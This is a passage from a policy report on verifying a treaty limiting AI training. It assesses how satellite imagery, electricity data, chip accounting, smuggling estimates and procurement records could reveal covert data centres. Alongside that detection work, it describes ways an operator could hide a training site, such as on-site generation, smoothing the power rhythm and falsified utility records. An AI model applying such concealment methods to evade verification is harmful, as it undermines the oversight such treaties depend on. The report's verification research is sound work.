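Zhang and colleagues then altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its readings up or down from 2018 onwards. Of 200 previously correct answers, 107 became wrong. The models could have caught every alteration by checking another satellite, but they attributed the change to the instrument in only 3.5% of the failed runs. In a national search, a thermal sensor that drifted slightly warm could make thousands of idle buildings appear to have started up in the same month. The remedy is to compare satellites routinely. The data for this were already in the archive, so the failure was one of analysis, and better AI analysts should be able to overcome it.

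*Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) reports that most models struggle when given several images at once. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could partly avoid this problem by comparing pixel values in code, which works well for measurable changes but less well for identifying new objects.

### What an AI analyst would add

The clearest gain is that more of the imagery gets examined. If a human analyst spent one minute on each of China's 2.4 million squares, one pass would take about 20 working years. Examining monthly images from a four-year period would take nearly 1,000 working years. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 4.7 minutes per question. At that speed, 100 copies could answer one question about each 20-by-20-kilometre area in China in less than a day.

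The archives in that test are too coarse to show chillers, and sharp images of the whole of China would cost at least $144 million per pass at the lowest commercial price of $15 per square kilometre. A practical search would therefore have two stages. The AI analyst would first search free, coarse images for places where something large has appeared since the relevant AI chips went on sale. The collector would then buy or take sharp images of only those places. If the first stage cut the candidates from 100,000 to 5,000 without losing either hidden site, the chance that a flagged building is a hidden site would rise from 0.19% to 3.7% with the same classifier.

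The first stage would work best against new construction. An operator who moved into an existing factory, as xAI did in Memphis, would add only equipment outside the building, which might fill a few pixels of a coarse image. The type of chip also matters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where Huawei's chips provide an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, the secret site would need about 210 megawatts, so a state relying on these chips would have to hide more than twice as much cooling equipment.

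No one has yet shown that an AI analyst can keep false alarms low enough across a whole country, or that it can reliably detect sites whose operators are hiding them. The uncertainty about detection matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a collector thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site, searches all of it, and rules out every flagged building. If the search detects 95% of hidden sites, the chance falls to about 1%. If concealment cuts the detection rate to 50%, the chance falls only to about 11%.

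## Electricity use as evidence

A search of satellite images produces a list of buildings that might be data centres. Electricity use can shorten that list, because few customers draw a lot of power day and night. It may also help show whether a data centre is training a model or only running one, which overhead images can't show. But the most useful electricity data belong to the utility that supplies the site, and in many countries the state controls the utility.

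### A day, a run and a second

Engineers measure how steady a load is by its load factor, the average power over a period divided by the peak. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives a daily load factor of 98.7% for training and 92.3% for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. Both figures are based on load profiles from a modelling tool, but evidence from a real fleet is similar. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) used 185 days of job records to reconstruct the power use of 155,410 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba. The fleet did both training and inference and needed about 56 megawatts. The gap between its highest and lowest hours in a day averaged only 6% of that.

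Hourly readings are therefore a poor way to tell training from inference, because the difference is a few percentage points and the weather could hide it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, where planners set aside about a tenth of the power for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Cooling needs more power in summer.

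*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares the electricity use of a training run, at hourly resolution, to a large and fairly constant industrial load that lasts from several days to several months. An aluminium smelter's load is just as steady, because its metal must stay molten, and a chip factory also runs around the clock. A hospital never closes, but it uses more power by day, when its offices and operating theatres are busy.

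The differences appear within seconds. During training, all the chips calculate at close to full power, then pause to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents production data in which a chip's power falls almost to its idle level during these pauses. The cycle can repeat every second or every few tens of seconds, and a large site's load can swing by tens of megawatts. Pauses to save copies of the model cause further dips. A smelter's load has no such cycle. An electric steel furnace's load does fluctuate, but irregularly, as scrap melts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas grid official who likened AI data centres to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps".

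Size matters as much as shape, because large loads have fewer look-alikes.

| Steady load | H100-equivalents | American homes | Comparable loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 8,000 | Large hospital or university campus |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 80,000 | Small aluminium smelter, large Bitcoin mine |
| 1,000 MW | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | Very large smelter, or the output of a big nuclear reactor |

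Many ordinary electricity customers use as much power as a covert project drawing 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten list paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and hospital campuses among the customers with continuous loads of that size. At 1 megawatt, they add hotels, cold stores and supermarkets. A site drawing 1,000 megawatts could hardly pass for anything but a major industrial plant.

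### Reading the rhythm from a meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a facility's main supply could reveal training. The paper's program divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for one frequency that stands out and drifts only slowly from frame to frame. Training produces such a fluctuation at roughly one cycle per second, while inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies. In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without training.

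The meter has to take at least two readings a second; with only one, detection fell to about a third. Utilities usually compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues, and at that resolution the rhythm averages out completely. If only billing records survive, the data is too coarse for even a better AI analyst to determine whether a site was training last March.

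An operator can try to disguise the rhythm of a training run's electricity use. Kimpson and colleagues still detected 87% of simulated runs within a day when they tested the most effective disguise they found. Their method would produce about one false alarm for every 1,000 innocent sites monitored for a day, which is far better than the image classifiers considered earlier are known to achieve. In a small real experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

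That figure depends on simulated power data, and particularly on the researchers' own model of inference. The program detects a regular cycle in power use, so some kinds of bulk inference could also trigger it. Operators also have a legitimate reason to remove the cycle, because large power swings can damage generators. Ardestani and colleagues smoothed out the swings across Meta's training cluster and lost less than 3% of performance. Nobody has tried the detection program on measured power from a site like that, so hiding training may reduce performance less than the simulations suggest.

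A related method is aimed at training runs that span several sites, which Scher and Thiergart gave as a reason not to rely on finding secret data centres. Grid operators already record the power at each substation about once a second. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, calculate how much of the variation across a group of substations follows a single common pattern. If the substations vary equally and each pair has the same correlation, the formula is:

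Common share = (1 + (number of substations − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of substations

The method measures how much of the variation in electricity use across substations follows a single shared pattern. For three substations whose use is uncorrelated, this share is a third. If the correlation between each pair rises to 0.8, the share rises to 87%. In a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the method distinguished coordinated activity from ordinary operation and indicated which substations were involved. It could reveal a link between sites that each look unremarkable. However, electricity use would probably be less correlated at sites that exchanged results less often, and the collector would need readings from all the relevant substations.

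### What is visible without the utility

A foreign service can see much of the equipment that delivers power. Scher and colleagues point out that the transmission lines serving smelters and desalination plants are visible even in public satellite images. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. The transformers at a substation set a rough upper limit on how much power the site can draw. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that SatVu used a thermal image of the Rockdale Bitcoin mine to tell active sections from dormant ones.

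An AI analyst could trace every high-voltage line in imagery of a country to its end and assess whether the customer there plausibly needs that much power. This would be a useful independent check on the search for cooling equipment, since a false roof over the chillers would not hide a substation. However, it would show only the site's maximum load and provide little information about how much power the site actually uses.

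Very large training runs may also affect the grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second. Everyone connected to a grid shares its frequency, so in principle a foreign service could look for such oscillations with a sensor plugged into an embassy wall socket. The service would learn that a large load was fluctuating, but would struggle to locate it.

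Meter data are much more informative, but the suspected state is in the best position to falsify them. The tamper-evident meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose belongs to the verifier, so the host must agree to its installation. It is suited to a declared data centre whose operator says it only does inference, but it does not help find undeclared sites. If a treaty instead relies on the utility's records, a state that controls its grid can omit the secret site or attribute its consumption to a steelworks.

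Stolen records are harder to falsify, provided the state doesn't expect the theft. They also contain a physical check, because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it plus losses. A forger would have to change many readings consistently, and an AI analyst is well suited to finding inconsistencies. The check works at the level of a substation but not for a whole country. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, which implies an average national load of about 460,000 megawatts. A secret site of 100 megawatts would add 0.02%, far less than the grid loses as heat in its wires.

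### Generating power on site

An operator can avoid the utility altogether by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. On-site generation is also becoming normal for lawful data centres, so a site with its own power plant will attract less suspicion.

An operator can keep a covert site out of the utility's records by generating power there with gas turbines, but this makes the site more visible from above. A gas turbine converts perhaps 35 to 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 100 megawatts releases another 150 megawatts or more as waste heat, mostly in hot exhaust. The turbines also need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries. Satellites can photograph the added equipment, while a foreign intelligence service might never have obtained the utility's records.

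Thermal images can help show which turbines are running, as they did at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group that has since gone to court over xAI's turbines, commissioned the aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines there. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the city's mayor, Paul Young, then said only 15 were running. The photographs couldn't show whether he was right, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. On 24 April 2025, about two weeks after the first flight, SELC had the site photographed again with a thermal camera, and the images showed that more than 30 turbines were hot.

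SELC was a party to the dispute, but the mayor had made a precise claim and the images contradicted it by a factor of two. Most declarations will be harder to test. The aerial thermal camera recorded one moment rather than a month of operation, and it measured nothing about the computers.

The finding had little immediate effect. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* quotes a SELC lawyer as saying they had hoped the county health department would step in, but that it never did. SELC says xAI removed the extra turbines only after a formal threat to sue in June. At xAI's next power plant, in Southaven, Mississippi, neighbours' noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that turbines were running, and thermal drone footage came later. In Memphis, too, residents noticed the turbines before anyone photographed them from the air.

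### Illegal Bitcoin mining as a natural experiment

Bitcoin miners also run computers at a constant load, and some governments have tried to stop them. Illegal mining is therefore the closest thing to a real test of whether electricity use reveals hidden computing.

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. The University of Cambridge's map of the industry showed China's share of the world total falling to zero that summer, then returning to about a fifth by September. The map relied on location data from some of the pools in which miners combine their computing power. So much equipment is unlikely to have left and returned within weeks, and the Cambridge researchers suspected that miners had stayed and disguised their locations by routing their traffic through foreign servers. If so, the error was in the data, and better analysis of the same data would not have corrected it.

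If the world's miners were drawing 10 gigawatts at the time, a fifth would be 2 gigawatts, as much as 20 secret 100-megawatt sites would use. The Chinese government had access to every utility's meter data and had declared mining illegal, yet mining on that scale apparently continued. The map can't show whether officials failed to find the mines or found them and ignored them. The miners' return was revealed by their network connections, not by electricity data.

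Malaysia and Iran have a different problem, since many of their illegal miners steal electricity or exploit subsidised prices. A utility can detect theft by comparing the power it delivers to a district with the power it bills there. This works because the utility is losing money and wants to find the cause. There is no reliable count of the mines that raids have missed.

Covert training projects could be easier or harder to find than illegal cryptocurrency mines. A miner can spread machines across hundreds of sheds and shops, because they don't need fast links to one another, and each shed may use no more power than a small workshop. A training project with 100,000 chips in one place should be much easier to notice. But illegal miners hide from their own government, while a state's covert project would have that government's help. The utility would supply the power deliberately, so nobody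 would report a loss. We therefore can't estimate the detection rate for covert training sites from the miners' success, though that success does suggest that having meter data doesn't guarantee finding hidden computers.

Lawful cryptocurrency mining adds to the number of sites that could be mistaken for a secret AI training site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The sites average 75 megawatts, close to the secret site's load, and the largest reach 500 megawatts.

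### Power monitoring in a treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's inspectors investigate every site with unusually high power use, including smelters and desalination plants, within ten days of the agreement taking effect. They regard electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier for states to share. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no role below that.

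The proposal is sound at 100 megawatts because there are few candidates, their power lines are visible, and an inspector who enters a smelter will see at once whether it contains computers. An AI analyst could reduce the number of visits by comparing each plant's output with its electricity use. Producing a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that diverted 100 megawatts to chips for a year would produce about 60,000 tonnes less than expected from its electricity use. The collector could detect the shortfall from shipments of ore and metal without entering the plant, but only if it also had reliable power data.

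Sharing electricity data is the weaker part of the plan because the data would come from the state under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten assume an operator who actively conceals the site, and they rate power monitoring as only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000. The treaty's limits create another gap. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days at peak speed, though a real run would take longer. The chips would draw 1 megawatt, about as much as a large hotel.

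## Counting chips that are unaccounted for

A collector may be unable to tell 1,000 H100s from a large hotel by their electricity use, but every one of those chips came out of a factory and somebody bought it. A *material balance* is the number of chips produced minus the number located. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. With an allowance for chips that have worn out, the sum is:

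Chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips scrapped

Unlike a search of images or power records, a balance starts with the chips rather than the places that might hold them. It can't show where a hidden site is, but it gives an upper limit on the combined size of all hidden sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips leave the same gap in the accounts as one cluster of 100,000, so splitting a project across many sites doesn't help to hide it from the count. More efficient hardware doesn't help either. Scher and Thiergart note that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, five years of progress would cut the secret site's power from 100 megawatts to about 10, close to the limit of satellite detection, but the site would still count as 100,000 H100-equivalents in the accounts.

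### The factories

Counting is feasible because few companies can make the parts. An AI chip needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic dies and does most of the packaging that joins them to the memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that nobody can yet build a covert factory for frontier chips. If they are right, the collector has to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

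Chip components can also be used to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much memory and packaging four American chip designers used each quarter and subtracts that from world supply. In the last quarter of 2024, the unexplained remainder rose to about 38% of all high-bandwidth memory, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new American export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December alone. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments would be enough for nearly 900,000 of them. The remainder also includes idle capacity, other designers' chips and errors in the model, so it is more useful for detecting a large stockpile than for measuring its size.

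Chinese chip production weakens the whole approach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Huawei's volumes are still small, at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 against Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Its chips are also weaker, and Feith notes that even the latest, the Ascend 950PR, lags behind the H100 of 2022. But at that rate Huawei would still produce enough to fill the secret site in under three months, and the production records belong to companies in the state under suspicion.

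The count also has to include stockpiled parts as well as finished chips, because dies may become working chips years after they leave the factory. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules, and that Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before the controls took effect.

### The published balance

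Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million can be traced to an owner and about 4.5 million can't. The figures are in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total. The traced portion matches the holdings of seven companies. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud and internet companies had 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. The cloud company CoreWeave and xAI account for the rest of the traced chips.

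| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese buyers, through official channels | 1.12 million |
| All others | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Most of the chips in the last category are probably in legitimate use. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than the secret site would hold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million. They judge, without a formal calculation, that about a million would remain, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

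The number of "traced" chips is also an estimate. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI uses the company's revenue to estimate how many of each model it sold. It then divides the chips among buyers, mostly using financial analysts' estimates of each buyer's share. For 2025, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown. Judging by its figures for Oracle, those two percentage points amounted to about 130,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of the year. The adjustment is minor for a study of the whole industry, but it represents more computing power than the secret site has.

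Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips don't include which country each chip is in. Its separate catalogue of data centres gives addresses, but counting only the chips at those addresses would leave more than half of the world's AI computing power unaccounted for.

A small error in the estimated total can cause a large error in the number of chips unaccounted for. An error of 5% in 20.2 million is about a million H100-equivalents, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Even if inspectors counted every located chip correctly, that error could make a million chips wrongly appear to be missing, or hide that many missing chips. To rule out a single site of 100,000, the total would have to be right to within 0.5%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Those intervals are for individual chip types and periods, and some of the errors will cancel out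 in the sum, but probably not enough to reach 0.5%. The total also covers only five chip designers and does not account for retired chips.

Timing causes errors even when nobody falsifies records, because chips can take weeks or months to pass from the designer through a server assembler to a working data centre. According to Voronoi's figures, the leading designers together shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 350,000 a week. If two sets of accounts record the same deliveries a week apart, their totals will differ by roughly that weekly figure, which is enough chips for three and a half secret sites.

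Governments would also have to agree on what to count. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China had 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, four times Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Much of the difference may come from the units, since CSIS counts individual chips and many of China's are weaker than an H100. If a treaty left older or weaker chips off its list, they would be missing from the balance too.

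### How many chips smugglers moved

Some of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "all others" category are in China. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got their chips through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies, not from sales credited to the seven large owners. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the number of smuggled chips, using two methods.

One side is diversion, the point at which chips leave lawful supply chains. The researchers compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that together allege about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power. The researchers reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never reached China. They then scaled it up to account for unreported diversion, assuming that between 10% and 80% of all diversion has been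 reported, with a median of 25%.

For the other side, resale inside China, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. They assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. They then raised the result because perhaps 18% of smuggled chips reach the user without passing through a dealer.

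| Method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of all the AI computing power in China. That many chips would fill more than six secret sites.

The combined interval is probably too narrow. The researchers averaged random draws from the two models, which shrinks the range to the extent that the models' errors are independent. But several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and much of both comes from the same few newspapers. Agreement with earlier work also adds less support than it might seem to. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but his figure and Epoch AI's dealer model both draw on an estimate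 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Smugglers moved about 350,000 H100-equivalents if the 282,000 alleged are 80% of the true total, and 2.8 million if they are 10%. The rate for chips has not been measured, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. More computing power would not narrow that range, because nobody knows how much smuggling left no public trace.

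The range is an outside estimate, and American intelligence agencies may have a better one. But enough chips for several secret sites got through even though the United States had strong reasons to stop this trade and legal power over the companies selling the chips. Either the agencies missed most of the trade, or they noticed it and it still wasn't stopped. Neither is encouraging for a treaty, though the second would be a failure of enforcement, which better analysis couldn't have fixed.

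A state's covert project could be harder to detect than the smugglers were. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters, which is where much of the resale evidence comes from. A state buying for a secret site would avoid such dealers. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct the earlier shipments, but by then the chips may have been running for a year. Even an exact count of the chips wouldn't show which buildings they went to.

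The trade has also changed since the estimate. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes reports that Beijing is letting Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance openly buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Lawful sales leave records that help account for chips, and they reduce the incentive to smuggle, although FDD expects smuggling to continue alongside them.

### Plan A's estimate of hidden chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most detailed forecast of what a state could hide from a treaty, though the AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would find most existing chips because they are in enormous data centres that use a lot of power, and would trace the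 rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that a state could declare.

The scenario's covert-project model estimates how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the diversion competently, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that the diversion succeeds if the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of it. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal, or 200,000 to 2.8 million of the scenario's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents. The median is 0.75%, or 1.5 million, before allowing for any chance of finding the project later. The storyline uses a smaller project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

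Members of the team say they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

If the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, as claimed, 1.5% would stay hidden, slightly more than the top of the model's interval. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone, which makes a large difference. China officially owned about 5.5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If it still owned that share, 1.4% of the world's total would equal about a quarter of its holdings, so an American negotiator told that 98.5% of China's chips were under audit could be badly misled.

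Recent smuggling suggests that the interval is optimistic. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, was 1.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and the median was more than twice that. But Plan A assumes far stricter controls than the ones these smugglers evaded, and many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare. Growth in the world's stock would also lower the percentage, since even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 0.8% of a stock of 200 million, but it would not reduce the number of hidden chips.

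Whether the percentage or the number of unaccounted-for chips matters depends on the danger. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a covert project could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, the loosest limit in the draft treaties, in less than three weeks, so a treaty based on such a limit would have failed. Plan A focuses more on the danger of a race, in which a project with less than 1% of the world's computing power would fall ever further behind the lawful ones. It estimates that the covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That depends on keeping better algorithms from leaking to the project, because an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation would help it as much as ten times the chips.

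### What analysis can tighten, and what needs records

An AI analyst could help most by comparing what each buyer purchased with what it could plausibly run. The cloud company Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This comparison is a material balance for a single customer. In the largest smuggling indictment, prosecutors say the front company had nowhere to put most of the servers it ordered. With a list of buyers, an AI analyst could use satellite images to estimate the capacity of each buyer's buildings and flag buyers whose purchases exceeded that capacity. It could repeat this every month for thousands of buyers. As long as the list existed, the question would be analysis-limited.

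It could also replace the guessed detection rate with a measured one. If photographs and sale contracts revealed the serial numbers of 10,000 chips on sale in China, and investigators had already linked 2,500 of them to known diversion cases, those cases would cover about a quarter of the trade. This method would overstate detection if large shipments were more likely to appear in both the sale evidence and the known cases, but it would be far better than an analogy with tax evasion. Epoch AI can't do this yet because it doesn't know how much its two sets of cases overlap.

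Both improvements, and the accuracy of the total, depend on Nvidia's records of which chip went to which customer. Better analysis of earnings calls might narrow the public estimates somewhat, but the companies already know how many chips they shipped, and disclosing those figures would narrow the estimates more than any amount of inference. The gain would be especially large for Amazon's own chips, where Epoch AI considers its estimates least certain. The United States could demand such records from its own companies, but China could get them only through a treaty or theft.

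For chips made in China, the positions are reversed. A foreign analyst could check Huawei's declared output against China's imports of memory and lithography machines, and a false declaration would have to be consistent with both. This check would work less well as China made more of its own memory and machines, because foreign trade records would cover fewer of the inputs. Manufacturers' records also stop at the first sale or soon after. If a buyer quietly passes its servers on, neither Nvidia's nor TSMC's records show the transfer, and the chips are still counted as located until somebody checks that they are there.

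## Procurement, shipping and payment records

A serial number can show that a chip is not at its recorded location. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters searched loan documents that companies had submitted to Chinese regulators. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes how they found that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The documents included the rack's serial number, which the reporters used to find in a public warranty database that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Shipping such chips to China requires an American licence. Three days later, Gigabyte said it was checking whether this was a rack it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia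 Server Found in China* (2026).

If it was, a material balance based on Gigabyte's sales would have counted the rack's 72 chips as located in Malaysia. But the reporters could trace the rack only because the borrower had to identify its collateral for a loan, which a state paying for its own secret site wouldn't need.

### Joining the records

Buying chips and installing them leaves paperwork with several organisations, and each document contains details that also appear in others.

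| Record | Who usually holds it | Details that connect it to other records |
|---|---|---|
| Tender or purchase order | Buyer, seller, sometimes a public procurement site | Product, price, supplier, stated end user |
| Company registration | Government registry | Owners, directors, address |
| Customs entry | Customs services at both ends | Sender, recipient, type of goods, weight, value |
| Bank transfer | The banks on each side | Accounts, amount, date |
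| Building permit | Local government | Site, owner, planned equipment |

An analyst turns these records into a network in which companies, people, addresses and shipments are points, and shared details are lines between them. The difficult step is *record linkage*, deciding whether entries in different records refer to the same thing. A matching serial number is enough to decide this, but a matching name often isn't, since more than 200,000 people in China are named Wang Lei. Two companies that each list a Wang Lei as owner probably have different owners, but if they also share a phone number, they are very likely connected.

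A large search can produce many false links between records. A million records contain about 500 billion possible pairs, so a program that wrongly joins one pair in 10 million would create 50,000 false links. Analysts therefore compare only records that already share something unusual. An AI analyst can find more such records than older software could, because it can read scanned invoices and match a company's Chinese name in one document to its English name in another.

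### An order placed in Houston

The case of Hao Global, a Houston shell company, shows how procurement, shipping and payment records can be used together. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents and corporate records.

In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight Nvidia H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was American, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

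The next buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company whose sole owner on paper is Wang Lei. Two other records link it to Shengda, a Shenzhen company. Somebody had registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips and named an AI company in Thailand as the end user.

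Federal agents stopped the first shipment of that order in Atlanta in February. The smugglers then sent chips through warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". According to prosecutors, the smugglers declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada. In May, somebody told agents about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and an undercover agent went to inspect them. Two other men charged in the case have pleaded not guilty.

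Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and more than $50 million of the funding came by wire from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

An AI analyst with all of these records could have raised the alarm in January. A small company receiving money and sending out the same amount two days later is a standard warning sign, and the website registration would have linked a supposedly Thai order to Shenzhen. But neither the bank nor Lenovo had both the transfer record and the end-user form, so the question was analysis-limited only for somebody who had collected both. Even together, the records lead to a logistics company. The published accounts don't identify the building where the chips would have run, which is what a collector enforcing a treaty would most need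 to know.

### How much open records miss

C4ADS, an American non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, has made one of the broadest searches of open records for smuggled chips. For its report *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records, and described three pathways by which restricted chips probably reach China:

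- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, the cloud company whose imports exceeded the chips Nvidia could find at its sites, has a web of owners who may have ties to China.

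The university purchases were easy to overlook because the chips were small items in large contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a state telecommunications institute that bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. A contract like this is good evidence that the institute bought the chips but weaker evidence that they were smuggled recently, because Nvidia could sell A100s to China until October 2022 and some may be old stock.

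The university chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain some 450 chips, bringing the total for C4ADS's two counts to about 500. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 physical chips, so the two counts cover roughly 0.1% of that estimate. The share would still be well under 1% if most of the shipments held cheaper chips. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) reports a similar search that found six shipments worth $642,060.

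C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents name and its procurement search covered about six months. Better analysis could find some of the missing trade. In an earlier project, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. At a minute per document, that review would take one person about a year, and an AI analyst could repeat it daily. The AI could also infer the chip from a server's model number or price, though most smugglers don't name banned chips on customs forms.

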